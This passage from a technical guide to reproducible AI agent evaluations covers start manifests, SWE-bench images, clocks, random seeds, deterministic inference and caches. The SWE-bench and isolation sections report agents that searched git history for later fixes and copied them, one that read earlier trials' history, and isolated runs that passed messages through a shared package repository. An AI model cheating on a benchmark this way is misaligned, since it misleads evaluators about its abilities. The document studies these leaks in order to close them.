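The user name is included because of cases like Microsoft's, where an agent chose Azure in a workspace that belonged to "azureuser". The start script is any program that changes the sandbox after the image loads and before the agent gets its first instruction.

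If $m$ is the exact text of the manifest, the evaluators can identify the whole starting state by one hash,

$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(m).$$

This works because the hashes form a chain. An image's digest is the hash of a short list containing the hashes of the image's settings and of each layer. Changing one byte in one file therefore changes the hash of its layer, then the image digest, then the "image" line in the start manifest, and finally $h$. When Solarin tried to rebuild an official image for the Go programming language, three of the five layers matched the published image. The other two differed in size by nine bytes and two bytes, so the whole image had a different digest.

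Two runs with the same $h$ had the same manifest, since the chance of two different texts sharing a SHA-256 hash is negligible. If the hashes differ, comparing the two manifests line by line shows which setting changed. The harness has to write the manifest with the same order and spacing every time, or $h$ will change even when the settings haven't. The run's log, rather than the manifest, should record anything that is supposed to vary, including the run's number, its starting time and, in a comparison of models, the name of the model.

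The harness should fill in the manifest by querying Docker for the image the container is using and the host for its kernel version. If it copies the image digest from a configuration file instead, the manifest records the image the evaluators intended to start, which may differ from the one that ran. The hash also can't reveal a difference in anything the manifest omits, such as a shared folder that the harness attaches to the container.

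### What Nix and Bazel would add

Pinning is optional in a Dockerfile, so a build with an unpinned package still succeeds without a warning. Nix and Bazel are designed to make such omissions visible.

For example, the Nix recipe for htop, a program that displays what a computer is running, names the source code by its release tag, 3.2.1, and gives the hash of the code that Nix should receive. Nix allows the download only if the recipe includes that hash. If the maintainers have since moved the tag, the hash won't match and Nix will stop. If it does match, Nix runs the build without network access.

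Stopping the build when a source has changed means the package can't be built without the original source. Rapaport and colleagues found 32 Nix packages that referred to altered tags, and confirmed build errors in seven of them. Nix's public cache often still has the original source. For an evaluation, a failed build is much better than an unnoticed change, because the evaluators learn of the problem before any agent has started.

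Nix includes a hash of a package's inputs in the name of its directory, so it can work out the name before it builds anything. Building with a different compiler creates a new directory and leaves the old package in place. The cache stores finished packages under the same names, so two teams with the same recipe will look up the same name and can download one finished package instead of each building their own.

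The hash in the name is computed from the build's inputs, not its output, so two builds can share a name and still differ. Malka and colleagues found such differences in every package collection they rebuilt for their 2025 study of Nix. In the June 2020 collection, a single update to the Python installer pip cut the share of Python packages that matched bit for bit to 6%. A start manifest should therefore give the digest of the finished image, even if Nix built it.

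Nix did much better than Docker, though the two studies ran different tests. More than 99% of the Nix packages could still be built, compared with 72% of the Docker images, and between 69% and 91% were identical, compared with none of the images. An image contains many packages, and one difference is enough to change its hash. The Nix study also took each package's source code and build tools from Nix's cache, whereas the Docker rebuilds relied on whatever was still online, so some of Nix's advantage comes from having stored inputs.

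A team can adopt Nix without giving up Docker, because Nix can build images that Docker runs. The team would keep its harness and change only the recipes. It would then find undeclared dependencies at build time. It could also change one library, build a new image, and know that the other inputs had not changed. However, the team would have to learn a new language and write a recipe for every environment, some of which need very old software. For example, SWE-bench includes tasks from 2015 that use Python 3.5. Nix also puts packages in unusual places, so programs that an agent downloads may not run as they would on an ordinary Linux system. That could make a task harder for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to test.

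Bazel works on a finer scale. It divides a build into small actions, hashes the inputs of each, and repeats an action only if its inputs have changed. A team that builds hundreds of images from shared code could use this to rebuild only the images that a change affects. But someone has to declare the inputs of every action. Bazel builds can also fail to be hermetic, because the rules that fetch outside code can do almost anything, although one setting logs the steps that may cause this. Bazel is a reasonable choice for the evaluators' own harness, but a poor one for the projects that agents work on, because converting a project to Bazel changes the code the agent sees.

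One of the checks Bazel recommends is to run the build in a container that holds only the source code and an explicit list of tools. If the build needs anything else, it fails with an error that usually shows what is missing.

A stored image gives every run the same start, so most evaluations don't need Nix or Bazel for that. These tools are more useful to a team that expects to revise its images for years and must explain each revision.

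### Future commits in SWE-bench images

A starting image can be identical in every run and still contain the answers, as SWE-bench's images did. Its tasks come from real bugs that programmers fixed, and each image holds the project's code from just before the fix. The build script for a Django task, for example, copied the whole repository from GitHub, ran `git reset --hard` to return to the right commit, and then removed the link to GitHub.

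These commands leave the later commits in the repository. The reset changes the files and moves the current branch back, but a tag for a later release still leads to the later code. Git also keeps commits that no branch or tag leads to until a cleanup removes them, and it has commands for finding them. When Epoch AI published its images, it warned that a model could use the later commits to cheat. It kept the history because it wanted its images to match the originals and thought that models of the time were unlikely to exploit it.

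Later models have searched the repository's history for the eventual fix and copied it. Jain used an AI auditor to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the agent had done this in 9% of them. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran audited a private benchmark that the company Superconductor had built from its own code. The agent had found the original solution in 49 of 339 runs, usually through git, and had reused it directly in 32 of them.

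SWE-bench's maintainers changed the build code to remove later commits, and did further work on it in early 2026. But *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares agent software on the same tasks, found that the code it used to build images cleaned only Python projects. The Multilingual images still held the fixes, and agents could find them by searching for the number of the change, which sometimes appeared in the task description. *Claw-SWE-Bench* then removed the later history and ran eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks before and after. Scores fell by 8 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 5 for Kimi 2.6 and 2 for Qwen 3.6-flash. Each score came from a single pass, so a drop of 2 points could be chance. But none of the eight models scored higher after the cleanup, which would be unlikely if the history had made no difference.

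*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) made a similar comparison on SWE-bench Pro, using images that had the same working files and differed only in their git data. Removing the later commits lowered Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%. The model had displayed the fixing commit with "git show" in only 4.67% of the tasks, so some of the drop must come from other commands or from chance. Jain reports a much smaller effect for the same model, whose SWE-bench Pro score changed by less than 1 point even when Cursor sealed both the history and the network. The agent software and prompts were different, and Jain notes that prompts affect how often models look for the answer. Evidently, the size of the effect in one setup doesn't reliably predict its size in another.

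One of the two main ways to repair the history is to replace it with a single commit. Cursor deletes the repository's git data before the agent starts, creates a new repository with one commit, and restores the original data only for scoring. Paina and colleagues create the commit as the last step of the build, so that the agent starts with no uncommitted changes. This method is simple and hard to get wrong, but the agent loses the project history that a human programmer would have, and software that works out its version number from git has to use a default.

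Superconductor instead keeps the history up to the starting commit and removes the rest. Its cleanup deletes all other branches, tags and links, clears git's reflog, and then deletes every commit that is no longer reachable. If the cleanup skips one of these steps, the fix may remain in the repository. When Superconductor reran its benchmark, it found no sign of later commits in the agents' logs, though it had also blocked access to GitHub. Some benchmarks need the earlier history. In one type of task in *SWE-Time* (2026), the agent searches a project's history for the commit that introduced a fault. The benchmark cuts the history at a date chosen for each case and keeps the original identifiers of the earlier commits.

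Saving disk space can undermine either repair. Epoch AI made its images smaller partly by letting many Django tasks share one complete copy of the repository, which includes history from after nearly all of those tasks. LogicStar avoided this by putting each project's tasks in date order and storing only what changed from one to the next. Each image builds on layers from earlier tasks, so it contains no later history.

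### Why old copies keep the fault

Repairing a recipe changes only the images built from it afterwards. Existing images can't be modified, so every copy downloaded before the repair still has the fault. That is how the later commits got into Cursor's runs, because according to Jain, the company had copied its images before SWE-bench fixed them. Any image built on top of a faulty one also inherits the fault.

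Pinning makes this more likely. A harness that pulls an image by digest will get the faulty version for as long as a copy exists, while one that pulls the tag "latest" may pick up the repaired image without anyone noticing. Pinning is still useful, because a silent repair halfway through an evaluation would leave the early and late runs with different starting states. But somebody has to follow the benchmark's corrections and decide when to move to a new digest.

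Evaluators who find such a fault can rebuild the image from the corrected recipe, but they may also get newer packages and won't know which change affected the scores. It is safer to start from the stored image and remove only the history. Epoch AI does a version of this for SWE-bench Verified, where it still uses images based on an older release of SWE-bench and deletes the later commits each time a container starts. The image digest then no longer identifies the agent's starting state, so the start manifest also needs the hash of the cleanup script. Alternatively, evaluators can run the script once, store the result as a new image, and use that image's digest.

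Published scores should also come with the image digests. The name "SWE-bench Verified" covers images from before and after the repair, so a reader who has only the name can't tell whether the agent had access to the fixes. If maintainers published the digests of their faulty images, anyone could check an old result against the list.

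## Controlling clocks, timestamps and randomness

A stored image gives every run the same files, but runs still start at different times and draw different random numbers. Evaluators can remove much of this variation. Some programs stop working without it, though, so evaluators first need to know where it comes from and which parts affect the score.

### How time enters a run

| Source of time | Does it leak between runs? | Does it reveal something about the task? | Does it make runs differ? |
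|---|---|---|---|
| File modification times | Only on a shared disk, where they show which files an earlier run changed | Yes, if evaluators edited some files later than the rest | Yes, if each machine builds its own image |
| Build dates in programs and logs | No | Yes, they can show that software is newer than the task | Yes, between separately built images |
| System clock | Only if one run can change a clock that another uses | Yes, an agent can compare today's date with the date of the last commit | Yes |
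| Expiring certificates and tokens | Only if runs share a token and one of them renews it or uses it up | Rarely | Yes, later runs fail |
| Tests that fail after a certain date | No | Rarely | Yes, later runs fail |

File dates are easy to forget. Suppose the evaluators made the login task by adding the fault to one file of a working program. `ls -lt` lists the most recently modified files first, so it puts the faulty file at the top. Every run gets the same hint, so it is an undeclared input rather than a cross-run leak.

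A test that depends on the date can distort a comparison even if the image never changes. Suppose one of the login tests creates a session that expires on 1 January 2027 and checks that the user is still logged in. A correct repair passes in December 2026 and fails a month later, so a model evaluated in January looks worse than one evaluated in December.

Running the reference solution on the day of each evaluation will catch tasks that have broken because the date changed. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trains agents on long software tasks, left 17 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks out of its scores, two of them because the reference solution failed its own tests. But a failing reference solution doesn't prove the date caused the failure. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, notes that tasks also break when package versions, public services or web pages change after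 release. If the tests pass again with the clock set back and everything else unchanged, the date was the cause.

### Normalising file dates and order

Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* calls dates the biggest source of differences between builds and recommends leaving them out where possible. For tools that have to write a date, the project defined the environment variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. It holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and tools that support it write that date instead of the current one. According to the Reproducible Builds (2015) specification, the value must depend only on the source code and should normally be the date of the last change to that code.

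The specification also describes clamping, which pulls later dates back to a limit and leaves earlier ones alone. If $T$ is the limit and $t$ is a file's date, the new date is

$$t' = \min(t, T).$$

The archive program GNU tar can do this with its `--clamp-mtime` option. The step matters for code from git, because git doesn't restore the files' original dates. They get the date of the download instead. For an evaluation image it is simplest to give every file in the working folder one date, here 1 June 2019:

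```sh
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1559347200
find /work -exec touch -h -d @$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH {} +
```

This command can't change dates stored inside files. Python, for instance, includes a timestamp in its compiled files by default, as Solarin found when comparing rebuilt images. File order differed in 78% of the 954 comparisons that Solarin analysed. A program that handles files in the order the disk returns them can therefore behave differently on two machines, unless it sorts the list first.

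Most of Solarin's images still differed once the dates matched, so fixing dates doesn't remove the need for a stored image. A stored image already gives every run the same file dates, so the main reason to normalise them is to remove hints like the one in the login task.

### Changing the clock

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH doesn't change the system clock, so an agent that runs `date` still sees today's date. Evaluators can change what the agent sees with libfaketime, a library that loads into each program, intercepts its requests for the time and returns a date they choose. Reproducible Builds says that libfaketime works well in some cases but goes wrong if a program relies on time differences, and that it caused trouble with parallel compilation in the Tor Browser.

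*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) points out that intercepting library calls in this way misses statically linked programs, which carry their own copies of the library code. Interception also misses programs that call the kernel's time functions directly. And since an environment variable loads the intercepting library, an agent can see the variable and remove it.

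Linux time namespaces can change a container's uptime but not its date. The Linux man-pages' *time_namespaces(7)* lists the two clocks they cover: the monotonic clock, which programs use to measure intervals, and the boot-time clock, which also counts time the machine spent suspended. The developers left out CLOCK_REALTIME, the clock that gives the date, to avoid added complexity and overhead in the kernel. In the manual's example, a machine that started 21 hours ago appears to have been running for over a week, while the date stays correct. Time namespaces can therefore hide the host's uptime from the agent and keep timers consistent when a container resumes from a checkpoint, but they can't set the container's date to 2019.

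A virtual machine has its own kernel and therefore its own clock, so evaluators can set its date at startup if they also turn off automatic time correction.

A false date can break connections to real servers. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks the start and end dates on the server's certificate against its own clock. In a sandbox set to 2019, a certificate issued in 2026 isn't valid yet, so the connection fails. The server usually checks the dates on tokens and signed requests, and if it accepts only recent requests, it rejects one dated 2019. One-time login codes also fail if the program computes them from the time. The agent sees a confusing network error and may spend much of the run on it.

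Setting a sandbox's clock to the correct date can also cause problems. Some Debian package indexes have an expiry date, so a sandbox set to today's date may reject the 2019 archive that suits its task.

A false clock works best in a sandbox with no outside connections, or one in which every service uses the same false date. But *Arctic-SWE* found nine SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests contact live websites, including the testing service httpbin.org. These tests time out without a network, whatever the agent submits. If the sandbox has a network but its clock is set to 2019, any test that uses an encrypted connection could fail because the website's certificate would not be valid yet.

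The clock can cause build tools to fail even without network access. `make` recompiles a file only if the source is newer than the compiled copy. If the clock is earlier than the dates in the image, the agent's repaired source file looks older than the faulty compiled copy, so `make` doesn't rebuild it and the tests fail. Python normally checks the source file's date and size to decide whether its saved compiled code is current, so if the clock is frozen, it can miss an edit that doesn't change the file's size. Evaluators should set the clock later than every file date in the image and let it run.

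### The jq case

Changing dates doesn't help if the software itself is too new. In the jq task that Jain describes, a newer copy of jq led the agent to infer that somebody had already fixed the 2019 bug.

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH could have made the program look older without changing its behavior. Setting the clock to 2019 would have hidden today's date, which the agent didn't need, and given the agent another inconsistency to notice, because the program was from after 2019. So evaluators should match the software to the task before deciding whether to change the clock.

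There is some reason to set the clock back, since an agent that sees a date in 2026 and a project whose last commit is from 2019 can guess that the solution is public. But Jain notes that models can sometimes tell they are in an evaluation when a task comes from an old public repository, and a false date doesn't disguise the repository. Jain describes a single task, so it isn't clear how often dates or versions reveal an evaluation. For most tasks based on old bugs, installing old packages and closing the network probably helps more than setting a false clock, and it breaks less.

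### Clones that are too alike

Evaluators can also make starting states too similar. A snapshot that includes memory lets a virtual machine start with its programs already running. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that on Amazon's cloud service, booting a small virtual machine takes about 200 milliseconds and setting up a customer's program can take up to a minute, but restoring a snapshot can take as little as 4 milliseconds. *Aquifer* (2026), which describes a system for storing such snapshots, explains that a snapshot shared by several machines must never change, so that each sees the same initial state.

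That initial state includes the random-number generators. Most programs use a generator that starts from a random value, the seed, and computes each later state from the one before it. Two clones with the same generator state therefore produce the same random numbers until something gives one of them a new seed.

Suppose fifty runs of a task start from one snapshot, and a program already running in the snapshot generates random test data for the agent. All fifty runs may get the same data, so if it happens to be easy, the evaluators count one lucky draw as fifty separate results.

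Clones can also interfere with each other through a shared service. Brooker and colleagues explain that many services use random identifiers to recognise repeated requests, and treat two requests with the same identifier as one. If two runs place an order in the same test shop with the same identifier, the shop may ignore the second order and the second run may fail. This cross-run leak happens only because the starting states were identical. Clones that wait a random time before retrying will also all wait the same time, then contact an overloaded server together. If a sandbox holds real encryption keys, repeated random values can make its encrypted messages readable to outsiders.

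Giving the kernel's generator a new seed isn't enough, because programs such as Java's keep their own generators in memory. Brooker and colleagues compare three ways for a program to learn that it is running in a clone:

- The program marks part of its memory for the kernel to erase before the snapshot. When it later finds zeros there, it gets a new seed.
- VmGenId, a Microsoft design, gives each restored machine a new 128-bit random number, which can also serve as the seed.
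- SysGenId, which Brooker and colleagues proposed for Linux, is a counter that goes up after a restore. Programs can confirm that they have noticed the change, and the system can wait for them all before giving the machine any work.

Getting a new seed took 11 microseconds from the kernel and 0.6 microseconds from the processor, so speed is no reason to skip it. Since version 5.18, released in 2022, Linux has had a driver that reseeds the kernel's random number generator when VmGenId changes. Other programs still have to get new seeds themselves.

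None of these methods replaces a random value that a program generated before the snapshot and still uses afterwards, such as a session identifier. The safest approach is to take the snapshot before starting any program that creates identifiers. Otherwise, a start script can restart those programs, write a new machine identifier and correct the clock, which may still be set to the time of the snapshot. Containers that start from a disk image are less affected, because their programs start afresh and only identifiers saved in files can repeat.

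Evaluators who want runs to differ in a repeatable way can choose the seeds. If $h$ is the hash of the start manifest and $i$ is the run's number, run $i$ can use

$$\text{seed}_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h \,\|\, i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two texts. Each run gets its own seed, and anyone with the manifest and the run's number can recompute it. Such seeds are predictable, so they shouldn't produce keys that protect anything real.

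### Deterministic containers

Evaluators could control clocks and random numbers together instead of one at a time. Navarro Leija and colleagues built DetTrace, a container in which the result depends only on the initial files and the container's settings. It intercepts programs' requests to the kernel and replaces any response that could vary. When a program requests the time, DetTrace returns a count of the program's time requests so far, so the program's clock always moves forward but is unrelated to real time. Random numbers come from a generator whose seed the user can choose. DetTrace also sorts directory listings, assigns artificial file dates, and runs a program's threads one at a time.

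The researchers tested DetTrace on packages from Debian 7, building each one twice under different conditions. In an ordinary container, none of the 15,761 packages that built gave identical results, and only 24.1% did after the researchers stripped out the dates. All 12,130 packages that DetTrace could handle came out identical. The researchers rebuilt 1,000 of these on a machine with a different processor and kernel, and the results matched there too.

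The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Package builds took 3.49 times as long overall. One biology program slowed by less than 2%, while another took 6.2 times as long when it used 16 processes. Two machine-learning programs took about 12 and 17 times as long as they did on 16 cores, mostly because their threads had to run one at a time.

The restrictions are a bigger problem for agents. DetTrace doesn't support sockets, the connections that programs use to communicate over a network, so it can't run a browser or a web server. Programs that wait by repeatedly checking a condition also fail. DetTrace also reports some processor instructions as missing, and an agent that runs one anyway can get an unpredictable result. Meta (2022) later released Hermit, which grew out of an earlier version of DetTrace and also translates programs' requests to the kernel.

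Even a perfect deterministic container would make only the environment's responses ($\delta$) repeatable, not the model's actions. Such a container is better used for scoring. If the tests need no network, the same submission would get the same score every time, whereas in an ordinary container it may pass on one attempt and fail on the next because of timing.

### Why temperature zero doesn't fix the model's output

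At temperature zero, a model always picks the token it rates most probable, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, explains why it often doesn't. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can matter:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

Thinking Machines Lab found that a model server can give different answers to the same request mainly because the batch size varies. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time, and the GPU routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. People often blame the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers.

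Runs that share a model server can change each other's wording, because the server's load affects rounding in the model's calculations. This is a leak between simultaneous runs, though no content passes between them. It mostly adds random variation to the scores, and would bias a comparison only if, for example, one agent always ran when the server was busier and the change in rounding happened to help or hurt it.

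Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens in 992 answers and as New York City in eight. When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a set of requests took 42 seconds with these routines and 26 seconds without them.

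Bjarnason and colleagues show how an early divergence between runs can decide whether an agent solves a task. Two runs on a Django task, both at temperature zero, shared their first 93 tokens. One then looked in a specific file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Server software soon adopted the method. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a deterministic mode for the SGLang server, with an average slowdown of 34%. The mode also lets users set a seed for each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even above temperature zero. This is useful because running at temperature zero can change what an evaluation measures. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, one model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, while another showed no significant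 difference. Evaluators can instead keep the recommended temperature and give each of ten runs a different seed.

These modes don't cover everything a server does. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and another server, vLLM, by comparing the exact scores the model gave to possible next tokens. They varied the batch size, how the server divided a long prompt, and whether it reused stored calculations from an earlier request. Three of the four setups matched in every comparison with a Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every category with a Gemma model.

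Stored calculations are especially relevant to agents because the harness usually resends the whole conversation at every step. The server may reuse its earlier work or, if other runs have filled its memory, recompute it, and the recomputed numbers can differ slightly from the stored ones. A tiny difference usually leaves the most probable token unchanged, but a long run has many chances for one to change it. Qin and colleagues' server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It is slower than both servers' ordinary modes and SGLang's deterministic mode.

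Other researchers have tried to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut a shared server's speed by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to standard sizes so that the server can keep using its faster routines. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can choose among these options, but they also need to keep the hardware the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs can change the output.

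With a hosted model, the provider controls the batching, the hardware and the range of temperatures allowed. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, doesn't claim that its runs are exactly reproducible, because it can't control the provider's batches or hardware. Some of the reasoning models it tested don't accept a temperature of zero. The remaining variation can be small on short tasks. *MemCode* (2026), which tests memory for past conversations, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, and the scores differed by at most 0.84 percentage points.

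Agent runs vary more, but hosting may not be the reason. Bjarnason and colleagues used one of their three models through its developer's service and ran the other two themselves. At temperature zero, the standard deviation between passes was 1.6 to 1.7 percentage points for the hosted model and 1.0 to 1.8 for the others.

Evaluators who use a hosted model can record the exact model name, the settings and the time of each request, and save every reply. Anyone can then repeat the run's commands in a fresh sandbox without calling the model and check whether the environment responds as it did before.

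## Separating caches, shared volumes and agent memory

Fixing the image, the clock and the random seeds gives every run the same start, but runs may still share storage while they execute. Sharing saves time and money, because fifty runs that need the same libraries don't each have to download them. Programmers share build results for the same reason. Their rule for doing so safely also works for agent runs, but needs an addition for anything random.

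### When a cache entry is safe to share

Bazel files the result of each build action, such as compiling one file, under a hash of the action's declared inputs, command and environment variables:

$$k = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{inputs} \,\|\, \text{command} \,\|\, \text{environment}).$$

A team can keep these results on a shared server with two stores. The action cache maps each $k$ to a list of output files and their content hashes. The content-addressed store holds the files themselves, each indexed by its content hash. A second machine that needs the same action's output computes $k$, finds the list and downloads the files instead of compiling them again.

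This is safe only if $k$ covers everything that affected the result. Bazel doesn't track tools outside the project's folder, so two programmers with different compilers in `/usr/bin` compute the same $k$ and wrongly share results. jmmv.dev's *bazel remote caching* (2025) describes a similar case where machines with different versions of the standard C library fill a shared cache with compiled files that don't work on the other machines.

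Anyone with write access to the action cache can attach any file to any name $k$, and because $k$ describes the inputs, nobody can tell from it whether the stored output is right. jmmv.dev therefore recommends accepting results only from automated build servers building reviewed code. The content-addressed store is less dangerous, because a bad file there does nothing until an entry in the action cache points to it. But a user could still upload so many files that useful ones are evicted, or download a private file by guessing its digest.

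An agent is an untrusted writer because nobody reviews its commands before they run, so runs should be able to read a shared cache but not write to it. Bad entries are also hard to remove. According to Bazel, outputs on the server can't be traced to the builds that produced them, so a team with a poisoned cache may have to delete all of it.

Even correct cache entries can cause a leak between runs. Suppose the first run spends twenty minutes compiling a library and caches the result. The second run loads the library in seconds, which leaves it about twenty more minutes for the rest of the task. To prevent this, evaluators can fill the cache before the first run and then freeze it, so that every run starts with the same entries.

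### Packages, compiled files and tool results

Downloaded packages fit the rule well, because an installer that checks the lockfile's hashes rejects an altered package whoever put it in the cache. But some installers, such as pip, also cache packages they compiled from source. The lockfile's hash covers the source code, but the compiled package also depends on the compiler and its settings. If runs share a writable pip cache, one run can install a library that another run compiled with unusual settings.

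The service that supplies packages can also let runs communicate with each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI runs that were meant to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared package repository, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Evaluators who know which packages a task needs can supply them in a read-only folder instead of running a live service. Otherwise, the runs need a package proxy, which is also a network connection.

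For compiled files, evaluators can close Bazel's gap by including the image digest in the cache key $k$. The digest covers the compiler and the system libraries, so results from different images stay separate.

Tool call results are harder to share because they depend on what the agent did earlier. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria et al., 2026) describes an agent that displays a file with `cat foo.py`, edits it and displays it again. A cache keyed only on the command would return the old contents the second time, and the agent would think its edit had failed.

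Their cache therefore compares the whole history of commands. In an evaluation, the name of the result of command $c_j$ would also have to include the hash $h$ of the start manifest:

$$k_j = \mathrm{SHA256}(h \,\|\, c_1 \,\|\, c_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, c_j).$$

If only the first part of the history matches, TVCACHE can copy a sandbox saved at the end of that part and run the remaining commands in the copy. The saved sandboxes never change. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues built the cache for training, where many attempts at the same task begin with the same commands. The cache had a stored result for up to 70% of tool calls, and the median call was up to 6.9 times faster.

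A matching command history guarantees an identical sandbox only if every command is deterministic and nothing else changes the sandbox. If a test fails at random one time in ten and the cache stores a failure, every later run with the same history gets that failure too. Cached results from outside the sandbox also go out of date. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that an encyclopedia lookup may stay valid for weeks, while financial data may expire in seconds. In an evaluation, it is safest to share only the results of commands known to be deterministic, such as copying a fixed repository, and to compute them before the first run.

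### How a response cache makes five runs into one

The build rule depends on each action having one correct result. A model's response is one sample from the many it might have given, so a cache can satisfy the rule and still spoil the evaluation.

If evaluators run the login task five times with a response cache keyed by the model's name, the settings and the conversation so far, the first requests will match because the starting states are identical. The cache then returns the same response to each run, which can make every later request match too, so the harness may record five copies of one attempt. Sealing the starting state more tightly makes this problem worse, because it removes small differences that would have made the requests differ.

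The effect on the score depends on the measure. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p = 0.6$, then over five independent runs pass@5 (at least one success) is 99% and pass^5 (all five succeed) is 8%. If a cache makes the last four runs copies of the first, both are 60%. The agent then looks less capable and much more consistent than it is. The average success rate isn't biased, but it is based on one independent attempt per task instead of five.

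In *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked a model twice to choose a number between 1 and 1,000, and it chose 92 and then 747. The usual cache, which stores one response per prompt, would have returned 92 both times.

The remedy is to add the run's number $i$ to the name:

$$k = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{conversation} \,\|\, \text{settings} \,\|\, i).$$

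Inspect keeps repetitions separate in its cache by default. UK AISI's *Caching* lists the epoch number (Inspect's term for the repetition number) as part of the cache key. Other tools may not do this, so they need checking. NVIDIA describes a cache that uses a hash of the request, so two identical requests match unless something in them identifies the run. Strands Agents' *Result Caching* describes a store that saves the result of a whole test case under the case's name and doesn't run the agent if a result is already there. Five repetitions with the same name and store would therefore give one run and four copies of its result. If the evaluators improved the agent without changing the store, they would get the old agent's result.

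Inspect's cache key doesn't prevent every mistake. Stored responses last a week by default, and a second evaluation with the same settings uses the same epoch numbers. Evaluators who repeat Tuesday's evaluation on Thursday may therefore get Tuesday's responses again and wrongly conclude that the scores are stable. UK AISI also warns that a general name such as "gpt-5.5" may come to refer to a newer version of the model, in which case the cache could return the old version's answers. A dated model name avoids this. Setting `per_epoch=False` removes the epoch number from the key, so repeated epochs of the same sample can get the same stored response.

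Copied runs may diverge partway through. A date in a directory listing is enough to change the conversation, and from then on the model generates new responses. But the runs still share their first steps, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that early differences can decide whether an agent solves a task. So evaluators can't assume that runs are independent just because their transcripts end differently.

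A response cache is still useful for replaying a run, for example to test a change to the scoring program. Dai and colleagues used theirs with a tool that repairs ambiguous programming problems. The first pass over 100 problems cost $1.10, and a replay gave identical results and cost nothing. Doubling the number of sampled programs cost $0.84 with the stored responses and $1.68 without them. The harness should label replays so that nobody counts them as new runs.

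### A read-only base and a private layer

The same rules suggest a layout for files. All runs share the image, the input files and the package folder, and none of them can write there. Each run's changes go to a private layer, and its results go to a new directory. For run 7 of the login task, the commands might be:

```sh
mkdir /eval/runs/login/07
docker run --network none \
  -v /eval/inputs/login:/inputs:ro \
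  -v /eval/packages:/packages:ro \
  -v /eval/runs/login/07:/out \
  login-task@sha256:41c9…
```

Docker creates the private layer automatically. When the agent reads a file, the system looks in the private layer first and then in the image. When the agent edits a file from the image, the system copies it into the private layer and changes the copy. If the agent deletes the file, the private layer records the deletion and the original stays in the image. These changes don't appear in other runs.

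Folders attached with `-v` bypass the private layer, so the inputs and packages have the `ro` option, which makes them read-only inside the container. Programs on the host can still change them, so evaluators should also avoid updating these folders during a batch. The results folder is writable, but only one run uses it. Plain `mkdir`, unlike `mkdir -p`, fails if the folder already exists, which prevents a restarted run from mixing its results with those of the abandoned attempt.

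The scoring program should run in a separate sandbox, with the agent's results mounted read-only and a new directory for each score. This also prevents one attempt from overwriting another's files, a problem that occurred in Wu and colleagues' test of SWE-bench Pro.

*AgenticECO* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this layout to compare agents that repair chip designs. The comparison ran inside a live engineering repository, where an agent might find an earlier repair or a table of results. The harness therefore copies the inputs into a read-only folder and records their hashes. The agent's environment contains no git data, old sessions, stored memories or output from other methods, and the agent can write only to a new directory. Its design tools create a new folder for each call and can't overwrite an earlier one.

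Before each launch, the harness searches every visible file, including text inside binary files, for forbidden material. In one pilot, it searched 55 files and found nothing. The search can catch an answer that is in the shared inputs and that a private layer would leave there, but only if someone has specified what to search for.

Git data needs particular care because an agent's work can remain there after its files are gone. In one case, Claude read the git history of previous trials. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks this affected or how it changed scores, so the case shows that agents will use such material but not how often.

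Restoring the project with `git reset --hard` doesn't reliably remove an earlier run's commits, just as it left the later fixes in SWE-bench's images. Git worktrees don't isolate commits either. Each run gets its own working folder, but all runs share one repository, so `git log --all` can show one run the branches that another created. In the layout above, each run's commits go to its own private layer, where other runs can't find them.

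### Separate namespaces in one service

Some resources, such as a big database or a hosted memory service, are too large or awkward to copy for every run. Evaluators can instead give each run a namespace, meaning its own account, folder or prefix within one shared service. This worked in Casheekar and Tangirala's demonstration, where private keys stopped all interference from late writes.

A namespace keeps runs separate only if the service checks every request correctly and the harness always sends the right name. A private layer avoids these mistakes because runs don't share a writable store. Both arrangements can still reveal something about other runs, even when the contents are safe.

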